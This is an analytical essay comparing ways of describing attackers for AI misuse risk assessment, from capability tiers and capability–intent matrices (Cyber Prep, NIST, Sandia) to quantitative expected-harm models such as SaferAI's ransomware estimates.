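For the money tiers, Zhang looked at what past attackers had spent, in 2026 dollars. His main source is Oftedal's study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The man who stabbed the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010 spent at most about $75. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000. The ransomware gang Conti spent about $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on making the nerve agent sarin. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because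 he has so few cases in it. It is also very wide, covering both a sect with $69 million and a state with RAND's $1 billion.

A more serious problem is that these figures record what attackers spent, not how much money they had. A knife attack costs little even if the attacker is rich, so the low cost of most plots reflects modest aims as well as poverty. Zhang does list the cost of laboratories and computing at each tier, which gives the limits some basis other than past attacks. But Oftedal's forty plots don't show that people who want to do much worse could not raise more.

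The time tiers have two sources. The American Terrorism Study covers 1,360 cases from 1980 to 2016, of which 272 have usable dates. About 5% of those plotters planned for less than a day, one in five for ten days or less, and 98% for three years or less. For hacking, Zhang used figures from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders spent inside a network before anyone detected them. The median in 2025 was 14 days, with about 42% of intrusions lasting a week or less and about 12% lasting more than six months.

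Zhang concedes that the two sources measure different things, since one covers preparation and the other the attack itself. Mandiant's figures also depend on the victim. If a company gets better at spotting intruders, its attackers will appear to have shorter time horizons, even if the attackers haven't changed.

### Intent in the small print

Most frameworks assume that the attacker means harm. Magic, for example, calls the attacker "malicious" and says no more about intent. This assumption causes no problems, because security measures, like door locks, are chosen to stop people with bad intentions. Several companies go further, however.

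OpenAI includes "terrorists" among its possible misusers of weapons knowledge. The word describes what people want but gives almost no information about what they can do, since Zhang's terrorists range from a man with a knife to a sect with a chemical weapons programme. It does suggest that the attacker wants to kill people for a cause and may not mind getting caught, which would matter when estimating how likely an attack is.

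Meta says it models "competent, incentivized adversaries". Competence is capability, but the incentive determines how much money and time an attacker will spend. G42's term "determined actor" may also refer to an attacker's willingness to spend them.

Anthropic's wording depends most on intent. One of its descriptions concerns the "strongest and most plausible" attackers who are "not bound by a credible governance regime". Strength is capability, and plausibility is closer to probability. The last condition presumably excludes organisations that laws, oversight or treaties would keep from misusing the model, so it concerns what they would be willing and allowed to do. This is roughly what the Pentagon does when it leaves France off its list of enemies. The condition could change the result a great deal, because the strongest attackers are states, and analysts who agreed about every country's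 capabilities could still disagree about which governments count as bound.

Zhang intends his ratings to describe an attacker without reference to identity or affiliation, but he brings motives back in with his two worked examples. One is a graduate microbiologist, whom Zhang calls "radically motivated" and ideologically committed, working alone in a shared university laboratory with less than $1,000 and one to six months. The other is a group of five criminals with $50,000 to $1 million and a time horizon of one day to one week.

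Zhang's tiers depend partly on motive. He gives the criminals a short time horizon because they want a quick payoff. If the same five people, with the same money and skills, wanted revenge on a particular company instead, they might keep at it for a year, and he would have to move them up to the top tier. Time horizon seems to be the attribute where capability and intent are hardest to separate, because it depends on both how long an attacker can keep going and how long he wants to.

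The examples also suggest that two people filling in the form would often disagree. The microbiologist has hardly used AI beyond ordinary consumer products, which fits the lowest tier, but Zhang puts him in the second, for people who run their own models. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but Zhang puts them in the tier for attackers who own theirs.

### Why a test can leave motives out

The best reason for leaving intent out of these descriptions is that it does not help a company design tests. To find out whether its model is dangerous, a company has to run a test and decide who takes part, what equipment they get, how much they can spend and when they have to stop. Knowing that an attacker wants to kill thousands of people, for example, does not help a tester decide whether to recruit undergraduates or virologists.

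Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley compared novices who had access to several leading AI models with novices who had only internet search. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate on questions about biosecurity. The researchers had to define "novice", but they didn't need to recruit people who wanted to build a weapon, which would hardly have been possible.

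Each of Zhang's ratings leads to a decision about how to test the model. If the attacker can only type requests, testers need only try to persuade the model to comply, but if the attacker can alter the model's weights, testers should alter them too. To imitate the microbiologist, Zhang would give planning tasks to people with doctorates, because the microbiologist already knows the biology. For the criminals, he would test whether the model can research a target over several sessions for people who know little about it. A company that called both attackers "moderately capable" would probably use the same test for both. Zhang also cites work by AISI which found that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers pay for more computation, so a low-budget test can make a model look safer than it would be in the hands of a rich attacker.

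Motive affects performance, since a fanatic will keep trying for months while a paid volunteer stops at the end of the workday. Testers can allow for this by giving volunteers more time or the model more attempts. Once they have quantified the fanatic's persistence, they no longer need to know his motive.

The argument works for running a test but not for choosing which test to run. Zhang's form allows 12,500 combinations of ratings (five tiers on five attributes and four on the other), and no company can test them all. Its staff have to pick a few attackers to imitate and a harm for each to attempt. The microbiologist tries to make a pathogen, rather than, say, steal a rival's research, because Zhang made him a radical, not because of anything in his six ratings.

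## How capability and intent are rated together

Zhang's form has no field for the microbiologist's motive. A *capability–intent matrix* rates motive separately, and several organisations have written scales for doing so.

### Singer's formula

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer wrote the idea down as a formula:

threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer was describing how governments come to feel threatened by each other, not offering analysts a method. His subject was close to the security dilemma that Jervis later explored. A government can only estimate what its rival has and wants, so it may feel gravely threatened by a rival that means no harm.

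Vandepeer found that intelligence agencies were pairing capability with intent long before Singer did in 1958, including in a 1928 British paper on Germany's military situation. He claims that analysts have since organised their assessments around these two parts, not that they have literally multiplied them. Some writers treat the formula as a definition. The political scientist Richard Betts wrote in 1998 that a threat consists of capabilities multiplied by intentions, and that "if either one is zero, the threat is zero".

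The formula multiplies capability by intent, which can rank attackers differently than adding them would. Suppose an analyst scores each from 0 to 10. A friendly country with nuclear weapons gets 10 for capability and 0 for intent, and a terrorist group gets 5 for each. Adding the scores gives both a total of 10, while multiplying them gives the friendly country 0 and the group 25. Multiplying is much closer to how the Pentagon treats a nuclear-armed ally such as France.

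Multiplying the two scores also makes extra capability count in proportion to intent. If a new AI model raised everybody's capability by 2 points, the threat from the friendly power, whose intent is 0, would stay at 0, while the threat from somebody with an intent of 10 would rise by 20. A ranking by capability alone would count the increase equally for both. This is probably the best argument for rating intent when deciding whether to release a capability. The scores here are only illustrative, because multiplying scores that are really ranks causes problems of its own.

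Capability and intent also appear together in law. America's National Security Act of 1947, as amended, defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations and people. Australian laws of 1979 and 2001 use nearly the same words. Britain's Intelligence Services Act of 1994 mentions only "actions or intentions", though British analysts also assess capability. These laws set out what agencies should find out, but leave them to decide how to combine that information.

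### The British threat level

Britain's terrorism threat level is probably the best-known rating that combines capability and intent. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets it by considering the available intelligence, what terrorists are capable of, what they intend, and how soon they might act. There are five levels, from low, when an attack is highly unlikely, to critical, when an attack is highly likely in the near future. The government has published no rule for combining the four considerations, so the level depends on the analysts' judgement. It describes the likelihood of an attack for the country as a whole and does not rate individual groups.

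The same two ratings help agencies decide whom to watch. Vandepeer quotes a parliamentary committee's report for 2006–2007, which said that some of about 200 extremist networks under investigation had both the intent and the capability to attack. Those networks are the priority. If a network has intent but no means, investigators may need to keep materials out of its hands. If it has the means but no wish to attack, they mainly need to watch for a change of mind. Investigators could not choose between these responses from a single score.

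### Three scales for rating hackers

Companies and government departments can rate computer attackers in a similar way. *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, explains how to do this with Cyber Prep. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, developed this method to help organisations decide how much security they need.

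Cyber Prep rates attackers on three scales, each with five levels. The capability scale covers resources, skill, knowledge and opportunity. The intent scale covers what the attacker wants, which consequences it hopes to avoid, and how strongly it feels about both. The targeting scale covers how narrowly and persistently the attacker pursues a particular organisation.

| Level | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
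|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Very sophisticated and well resourced; creates its own opportunities for continuous, coordinated attacks | Greatly determined to cripple or destroy an organisation or its work; hides its methods only as far as it needs to finish | Uses what it learns from scouting and earlier attacks to pursue one organisation, its staff, suppliers and partners |
| 4 | Sophisticated, with resources for several coordinated attacks | Determined to undermine critical work, now or later; very anxious to avoid detection | Uses what it learns from scouting to pursue one organisation and its key staff |
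| 3 | Moderate; can support several successful attacks | Wants particular information or a foothold from which to disrupt systems; worries about detection | Uses public information to pursue particular valuable organisations persistently |
| 2 | Limited; can support one successful attack | Wants critical information or disruption; does not worry about detection | Chooses a class of valuable organisations and attacks whichever is easiest |
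| 1 | Very limited | Wants to disrupt or deface; does not worry about detection | May have no particular target |

The intent scale combines an attacker's aims with their concern about detection, and the two don't always rise together. Concern about detection is absent at levels 1 and 2, appears at level 3, is strongest at level 4 and mostly disappears at level 5. An extremist who wants to destroy an organisation and doesn't care who knows it therefore fits level 5 by aims but level 1 or 2 by concern about detection. The top two levels also describe attackers who already have a presence in the victim's systems, which depends partly on capability.

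The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included very similar scales in the 2012 revision of its guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30. NIST's five levels run from very low to very high, with matching numbers from 0 to 100, and "moderate" covers everything from 21 to 79. NIST gives no formula for combining the three ratings, so assessors consider them together when they judge how likely the adversary is to start an attack.

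A made-up case shows how the rating works. Five residents of a small town believe that the regional water company made their children ill, and they want to shut down its pumping stations for good. One is a network technician, and the others have no technical skills. They have $8,000 and plan to use published attack tools. They have read the company's tender documents and its employees' online profiles but haven't yet interacted with its network. They campaign against the company openly but keep the plan secret. They are willing to spend years on it and go to prison for it.

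An assessor using Cyber Prep's wording would put the group's capability at level 2, because one technician with $8,000 and borrowed tools could support one successful attack but hardly several. The residents' intent would be at level 5, although they have no presence in the company's systems, because they want to destroy the company's ability to do its main job and care about secrecy only until they succeed. Their targeting would be at level 3, because it is persistent and aimed at one company but relies on public information, and level 4 requires scouting.

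### Combining mixed ratings

The residents score 2, 5 and 3, and the company has to turn those scores into one threat level to prepare for. Bodeau and colleagues describe five ways of doing this. A cautious organisation might take the highest rating, and one that tolerates more risk might take the lowest. Others might use only capability or only intent.

In the fifth method, called "capped by intent" here for clarity, the organisation takes the higher of the capability and targeting ratings, up to a maximum of the intent rating.

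| Attacker | Capability, intent, targeting | Highest | Lowest | Capability only | Intent only | Capped by intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five residents | 2, 5, 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Deranged person fixated on a government agency | 1, 5, 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Extremists planning to disrupt infrastructure | 3, 5, 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Disgruntled system administrator who leaks secrets | 4, 3, 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
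| Hackers extorting large companies | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Friendly state that may spy on its supporters | 5, 3, 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Long-standing ally | 5, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

All of these examples except the residents come from 11 scenarios that Bodeau and colleagues rated. The choice of method changes the result in ten of the 11, though they deliberately chose attackers with uneven ratings. Depending on the method, the ally and the deranged person can each be rated anywhere from the bottom of the scale to the top. Bodeau and colleagues don't recommend a method, because they think the choice depends on an organisation's attitude to risk. They assume that an organisation will use the same method for every adversary, which at least stops it from picking whichever one gives the answer it wants in each case.

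On this view, a capability tier is a matrix whose user ignores two of the three columns. This is a reason to record all three, since an organisation can disregard the intent rating later but can't work it out from a tier. Recording intent takes effort, though, and a doubtful number in a table can look more reliable than it is.

The choice of method also determines whether the rating shows uplift at all. Suppose a new AI model raised the residents' capability from 2 to 4. The lowest rating would rise from 2 to 3, capability alone from 2 to 4, the capped rating from 3 to 4, and the product in Singer's formula from 10 to 20. The highest rating and the intent rating would both stay at 5, so a company using either would see no change even though its most determined enemies had gained the means to act.

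The capped method has a different weakness in that it uses only an attacker's present ratings. Bodeau and colleagues justify the method by assuming that an attacker whose intent exceeds his capability or targeting will work to improve one of them. But someone rated 5 for intent and 1 for both capability and targeting still scores 1.

Organisations also differ in how much capability they assume beyond what they have seen. Some expect a determined attacker to acquire the skills it lacks, while others expect it to go on as before. After a break-in, some assume that the methods they can see are the attacker's best, while others assume that it is holding better ones back. MITRE encourages the more pessimistic view at its higher levels of preparedness. That view is sensible when the attacker is a patient foreign intelligence service, but it resembles Team B's reasoning about Soviet submarines.

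### Sandia's single ladder

*Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) instead rates attackers' will and means using eight standard profiles, with level 1 the most dangerous. Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US Department of Energy, developed the profiles so that intelligence agencies could warn power companies about an attacker without revealing its name or other secrets. An agency finds the profile closest to the attacker and gives the company its number.

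Each profile combines three attributes of *commitment*, or willingness, with attributes of *resources*, or ability.

| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical staff | Computer knowledge | Physical knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Years to decades | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
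| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

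*Intensity* is how far an attacker will go and what it will risk. At the high level, an attacker accepts any consequence, including its own members' deaths, and at the low level it won't risk prison. Duggan and colleagues left out what the attacker is trying to achieve because they thought existing methods relied too much on subjective views of political and social motives. The ladder therefore covers willingness to take risks, which is part of intent, but not aims. Two of the three commitment attributes are also largely abilities, since stealth is the ability to keep secrets and time is how long the attacker can spend.

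An agency loses information when it reduces all this to one number, as the five residents show. Their intensity is high and their stealth is medium. They can spend years on the plan, have one technical person with medium computer knowledge, know little about machinery, and have nobody inside the company. They match level 6 on stealth, staff, computer knowledge and access, and level 7 on stealth, time, physical knowledge and access. The two levels differ on four attributes, and the residents match each level on two of those, so they are equally close to both. Duggan and colleagues spaced the levels to prevent such ties.

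Both levels have medium intensity, so neither would record the residents' willingness to go to prison. Duggan and colleagues put Joseph Konopka at level 6. He called himself "Dr. Chaos", recruited followers in an internet chat room, and pleaded guilty in 2002 to federal crimes including arson and interfering with computers. His group did an estimated $2.5–3 million in damage to power and communication equipment. He said he did it out of a sense of intellectual superiority. A power company told only to expect a level 6 attacker wouldn't know whether that meant somebody like him or people who had accepted ruin in advance, and the threat of prison might deter only one of the two.

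Duggan and colleagues thought such cases were rare. They wrote that attackers with only one or a few technical people would not have high intensity, because they were unlikely to sacrifice themselves. But the four men who bombed London in 2005, two years before the report appeared, died in their own attack. The report also claims that attackers with more technical staff will necessarily have more knowledge, but level 7 on its own scale has more technical staff than level 6 and less knowledge.

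Five years later, Sandia compared its ladder with Cyber Prep. In *Cyber Threat Metrics*, Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012) acknowledged that the eight levels leave out attackers who are high on one dimension and low on another. They still saw advantages in a short list, since an analyst only has to find the closest match, and different analysts are more likely to agree. Consistency was important because Sandia was developing threat assessments for a programme that would examine many federal agencies every year. They also noted a possible defence, that capability and intent tend to go together. If so, a single ladder loses little information. It loses most about attackers who have much more of one than the other, such as fanatics without money and powerful states with no reason to attack.

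Sandia National Laboratories' *A threat analysis framework as applied to critical infrastructures* (2007) treats the ladder as only part of the analysis, and lists discovering an adversary's intent as a separate step from building generic profiles. A power company can choose its defences without knowing an attacker's aims, for the same reasons that a company guarding its model weights can, but the agency that decides whom to warn needs to know them.

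### Authority to attack

An organisation can have the means and the desire for an attack and still not carry it out because its leaders or supporters won't allow it. Williams (2009), in *Terrorist Threat Analysis*, therefore defines threat as the product of capability, intent and *authority*, meaning permission to attack a specific target by a particular method, and uses an al-Qaeda attack with weapons of mass destruction as his example. He also argues that analysts need to understand an adversary's culture and the people it hopes to impress, because both strongly influence what it does.

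Rating authority separately from intent is useful when some members of an organisation want to go further than the rest. The two overlap, since an organisation whose leaders forbid an attack doesn't, as an organisation, intend it. A separate rating is also more specific. A group's backers might approve of bombing an embassy but be horrified by the release of a disease, so the group would pose a serious threat of a bombing but perhaps no threat of releasing a disease.

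Anthropic's phrase about attackers "not bound by a credible governance regime" seems to refer to something similar. Authority matters least for a person acting alone, who needs nobody's permission. A model that lets one person do what used to take a team could therefore remove the need for permission as well as increase that person's capability.

### Attackers nobody has identified

All these methods start with an attacker that somebody can describe. Vandepeer objects that this approach suits states much better than terrorists. In 2011 he counted 195 states, all with known borders and governments, and 6.9 billion people who might in principle act alone or form groups. An agency can assess 195 states one by one, but it can't estimate the intentions of a group it doesn't know exists, and dangerous groups try hard to stay unknown.

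Even well-known groups can be hard to define. In 2003 the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman pointed out that experts still disagreed about what al-Qaeda was. Officials used the name for people in direct contact with Osama bin Laden, for groups he funded, and for strangers inspired by his speeches. An analyst who rates "al-Qaeda's intent" treats them all as one actor with one settled purpose. If they have different aims, or if members come and go, the rating may not describe any of them.

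Sandia's own example has the same difficulty. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of its capital, somebody flooded the websites of its ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic. Estonia never established who was responsible, but Duggan and colleagues rated the attacker as high-level, with high intensity, partly because the attacks lasted so long. They warned that the rating assumed a single organisation, and that if several had taken part, analysts would have to rate each separately.

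Police detectives also ask about means, motive and opportunity, but usually after a crime, when they know what happened and are looking for a suspect. Threat analysts have to judge capability and intent before anything has happened, and official inquiries have done little to test whether that works. An Australian inquiry in 2004, for example, criticised agencies for not knowing more about the capabilities and intentions of Jemaah Islamiyah, the group behind the 2002 Bali bombings. Vandepeer complains that such inquiries take the two-part model as their standard and so never examine it.

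Defenders of the capability-and-intent model can point to the plots that agencies have uncovered and stopped. Vandepeer accepts that these count for something, but by the same logic every plot the agencies missed counts against the model. He argues that analysts can go on using it if they know where it fails, and quotes the statistician George Box's remark that "all models are wrong but some are useful". The model is also easy to teach, which helps agencies whose staff change often.

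Another possible reply is that analysts can rate types of attacker instead of named ones, as Sandia does, but these ratings don't show how many attackers of each type exist. For example, a company about to publish a model's weights could describe an extremist with a biology degree and rate him 2 for capability and 5 for intent. The company would have assumed the intent rating as part of the description, so it still wouldn't know how many such people there are.

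## The argument for estimating attack probabilities instead

Some risk analysts would advise a company to estimate how many attacks to expect, how many would succeed and how much damage those would do. They object to capability tiers because tiers leave out how often people attack. They also object to matrices, because a score of 2 or 5 is only a rank and multiplying ranks can give meaningless results.

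### Expected harm

The analyst multiplies four quantities for each group of attackers and adds up the results:

expected harm per year = sum over groups of (number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success)

This is the usual formula, threat × vulnerability × consequence, with threat split into the number of actors and how often each one tries. Some invented figures show how it works.

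| Group | Actors | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gangs | 50 | 20 | 10% | $1 million | $100 million |
| Extremist cells | 5 | 0.02 | 5% | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Friendly state | 1 | 0 | 90% | $10 billion | $0 |

Intent mostly determines how often an actor tries and how much harm it seeks, while capability mostly determines whether it succeeds, though a gang with more staff can also make more attempts. The friendly state never tries, so its expected harm is zero, as it would be under Singer's formula. The five extremist cells together make only one attempt every ten years, but they account for a third of the expected harm because of how much harm they seek. If a model made the gangs and the cells 50% more likely to succeed, expected harm would rise by $75 million a year.

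### Scores that reverse the order

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox did much to turn his colleagues against risk matrices, the tables that combine a rating for frequency with a rating for severity. Organisations use them for risks ranging from terrorism to road building. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because hazards of very different sizes can get the same rating. A matrix can also rate the smaller of two hazards higher.

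Suppose a shopkeeper's table rates a hazard's likelihood as high or low, divided at 50% a year, and its loss as high or low, divided at £500,000. A hazard that is high on one and low on the other counts as medium, and a hazard that is low on both counts as low. Pilfering has a 70% chance of happening and would cost £50,000, so the table rates it medium. A break-in has a 40% chance and would cost £350,000, so the table rates it low. But the expected loss is £35,000 from pilfering and £140,000 from the break-in.

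These two hazards lie on a line along which likelihood falls steadily as the loss rises, from 75% for a trivial loss to zero for a loss of £750,000. Every hazard on that line rated low in the table has a larger expected loss than every hazard rated medium. Tossing a coin would put about half of these pairs in the right order, but the table puts them all in the wrong order. Cox's phrase for such cases was "worse than useless", which the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains along with his proof. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* points out that the pattern is common in terrorism, where the worst attacks tend to be the least likely.

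A capability–intent matrix can go wrong in the same way if more capable actors tend to be less inclined to attack. Wide bands, such as "moderate" on NIST's scales, make the problem worse. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the ranks with ranges of real quantities, such as a 5% to 20% probability per year, and carrying the uncertainty through the whole calculation.

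### Attackers who look first

Cox also criticized multiplication in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), arguing that the formula could misdirect the money that the US Department of Homeland Security was spending to protect infrastructure from terrorists. One weakness is that it leaves out any connection between the three factors.

Suppose a warehouse has a guard on half the nights of the year, and burglars succeed only when he is away. An inspector would put their chance of success at 1 in 2. If ten burglars a year come on nights picked at random, the owner can expect five thefts, as the formula predicts. If they watch the building first and come when the guard is away, the owner can expect ten.

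Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that an attacker may respond to the defender's estimates. In their example, a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. He chooses the third, so the two attacks the defender ranked as most likely don't happen.

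Past records can mislead too. In another of their invented examples, type B attacks succeeded more often than type A for both trained attackers (91% compared with 50%) and untrained ones (10% compared with 5%). Yet overall, 46% of A attacks had succeeded and only 11% of B, because trained attackers had carried out nearly all the A attacks and had hardly ever tried B. A defender who relied on the overall rates would strengthen protection against A, and the trained attackers would then move to B and succeed more often than before. This is a good reason to estimate harm separately for each group of attackers, as the expected-harm formula does.

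### The bioterrorism assessment

The best-known dispute over these methods concerned bioterrorism. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed its first assessment of biological threats, which a 2004 presidential directive had called for. Its analysts used an *event tree*, a diagram that starts with the first step of an attack and branches at each later step, with a probability on every branch. The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* describes how some branches stood for the terrorists' choices, such as their target and disease agent.

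The National Research Council, which advises the American government, set up a committee to review the work. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008), the committee concluded that event trees alone could not model terrorism, because terrorists are intelligent adversaries. Engineers can reasonably put a probability on a valve failing, since a valve doesn't adapt to the plant's defences. The committee wanted models in which terrorists observe American defences and choose whatever best serves their aims.

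Suppose terrorists could use agent A, which would kill 1,000 people, or agent B, which would kill 2,000, and analysts estimate a 70% chance that they choose B. The government can fund either a strong defence against one agent, which cuts deaths from that agent by 90%, or a weaker defence against both, which cuts deaths from either by 60%.

| Defence | Deaths if A | Deaths if B | Average, with a 70% chance of B | Most the attacker can kill |
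|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Strong, against A | 100 | 2,000 | 1,430 | 2,000 |
| Strong, against B | 1,000 | 200 | 440 | 1,000 |
| Weaker, against both | 400 | 800 | 680 | 800 |

If the government goes by the average, it should spend everything on B. But a terrorist who notices this will switch to A and kill 1,000 people, so defending against both would be safer.

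The department disputed the committee's finding and polled risk and decision analysts in support of its own method. It could fairly have replied that analysts can re-estimate the 70% for each defence. But to do that, they need a view of how terrorists choose, which is what the committee wanted them to model.

### Models with an intelligent adversary

Cox proposed two-level models as a replacement, as quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. In these models, the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence based on those predictions. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* applies this approach to biodefence, dividing a limited budget to minimise the greatest risk an attacker could cause. The last column of the table above shows the same calculation on a very small scale.

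Brown and Cox also consider what the attacker may find out. In their example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans, and a success would kill a million people. Both sides believe that plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance. The defender can either cut the deaths from one of the plans to 100,000 or cut the deaths from both to 200,000. If the attacker chooses the plan more likely to work, he chooses B, and the defender should concentrate on B.

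But suppose the attacker can test B beforehand. There is a 60% chance that he learns it will work and uses it, and a 40% chance that he learns it will fail and tries A. Defending only against B would then save an expected 540,000 lives, and defending against both would save 576,000. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can test can't assign a single correct probability to either plan. Brown and Cox recommend listing the probabilities consistent with what he knows and choosing the defence that does best in the worst case.

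They also argue that a well-informed attacker can be less of a threat, but this is true only of how often he attacks. An attacker who can test both plans learns 28% of the time that neither would work, and does not attack. He succeeds the other 72% of the time, because he attacks only with a plan he knows will work, while an attacker who can test nothing succeeds 60% of the time. An AI model that helped people plan attacks could therefore reduce the number of attempts and still increase the harm.

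All these models need an assumption about what the attacker wants. The simplest assume that he wants to do as much damage as possible and will certainly attack, which is close to the old rule of planning against capabilities. Models that give him subtler aims require judging his intent in detail. The simple version works for dividing up a budget, because the chance of an attack affects every option in roughly the same way. It helps much less with deciding whether to release an AI model, because the chance of an attack may determine whether the release does more harm than good.

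### Estimating harm from AI misuse

Researchers have recently begun to quantify the risk of attacks that use AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that frontier safety frameworks set thresholds for model capabilities, which are only the source of the risk. They want a company to be able to say, for instance, that if a model scores above a certain mark, the company is 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year.

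SaferAI's companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the strongest states. Murray and colleagues classify the attackers by RAND's operational capacity levels but don't rate intent separately, because they think it follows from the type of actor and the type of attack.

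Their model of ransomware attacks on small companies includes intent in its estimate of how many groups attack. It starts with about 700 *affiliates*, criminals who use ransomware that others have written and share the ransom with them. They assume that about 200 of these are groups of around ten people, which matches RAND's OC3. They then assume that 40% of the groups go after companies of the right size, that 40% of those both lock and steal the victim's data, and that 29% of those break in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 groups. Only the first step, from 700 to 200, concerns capability. The other three concern what the gangs choose to do, and together they cut the number by a factor of 20.

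The number of attempts also depends partly on motive. Murray and colleagues calculated that a group's staff would have time for about 150 attacks a year. Past successes suggested 350, and the number of ransoms a gang would need to stay motivated suggested 400. They settled on 200. With a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage each time, the result is:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

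The estimates range from 1 to 40 groups and from 75 to 500 attempts. Annual damage would be about $4 million if both numbers were at the bottom of their ranges and about $1 billion if both were at the top.

These figures describe attackers who get no real help from AI. To estimate uplift, the researchers asked nine security experts how each figure would change if attackers had models that could solve increasingly hard hacking problems. The experts disagreed far more about the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, whereas the number of actors has no fixed limit. But the three quantities they disagreed about most are also the ones that depend most on intent.

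For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. On ransomware, where they compared it with human experts, its estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Some of the humans' figures for the total increase in risk were more than ten times as large as the model's. SaferAI's results for those eight kinds of attack are therefore least reliable on the numbers of actors and attempts, though one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

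In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems available in late 2025 raised the expected harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has published similar work on rarer attacks. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asks what a worrying result in a biology test would mean for the risk of an attack. In his example, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. He uses past cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events to estimate how much more likely this would make an epidemic started by a lone terrorist.

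Any such estimate depends heavily on how many of the newly able people would try. Suppose there are 10 million of these students, so a million gain the ability. If one in a million of them made an attempt each year, there would be one attempt a year, but if one in a hundred million did, there would be one a century. A test of students' laboratory skills can't distinguish these two cases.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, do something similar for self-spreading programs that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. They note that few published models explain how AI hacking skills would lead to harm.

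### Thin data and wide ranges

Past attacks give little guidance when there have been only a few. Suppose an analyst counts two destructive worms in ten years. The simplest estimate is one every five years, but a standard statistical test can't rule out any rate between one every forty years and seven every ten years.

Estimating an attack's probability from past frequency is harder when there have been no attacks. Murray and colleagues correctly say in their paper on method that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is high. If the real chance of an attack were 10% a year, there would still be about a 4% chance of thirty years without one. For an attack that would kill a million people, the estimate could be anywhere from almost nothing to 100,000 expected deaths a year. The risk of a new kind of attack is harder still to estimate, because analysts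 who multiply past frequency by an uplift factor will get zero whatever the factor is.

SaferAI's models improve on single figures by giving ranges, but ranges can be wrong too. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should be less sure and give a wider range. Some of the nine security experts did this consistently, but others rarely did. In two of the nine cases, espionage by the strongest states and ransomware against large companies, the AI-generated ranges led to the mistaken result that AI made attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the AI model's ranges were narrower than the original ones, which cut off the rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average.

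A range also doesn't cover what the model leaves out. SaferAI's models don't include defenders who respond to AI with new defences, treat the rarest and most damaging attacks separately, or show how attackers would move between targets as defences changed. The National Research Council criticised the bioterrorism assessment for the last of these omissions.

Brown and Cox go further, claiming that experts' probabilities for what other nations, fighters or political leaders will do are slightly less useful than random guesses. They rely on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasts. The analysts they were criticising rejected the claim as unproven, and it would be harsh to apply it to every judgement about attackers, such as how many ransomware gangs exist.

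Numbers make disagreements easier to find. Two people who both call a threat "moderate" may have very different things in mind, but if an estimate assumes there are 10 ransomware groups, someone who thinks there are 40 can point to that assumption. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and damage stays the same, people can see that it was wrong.

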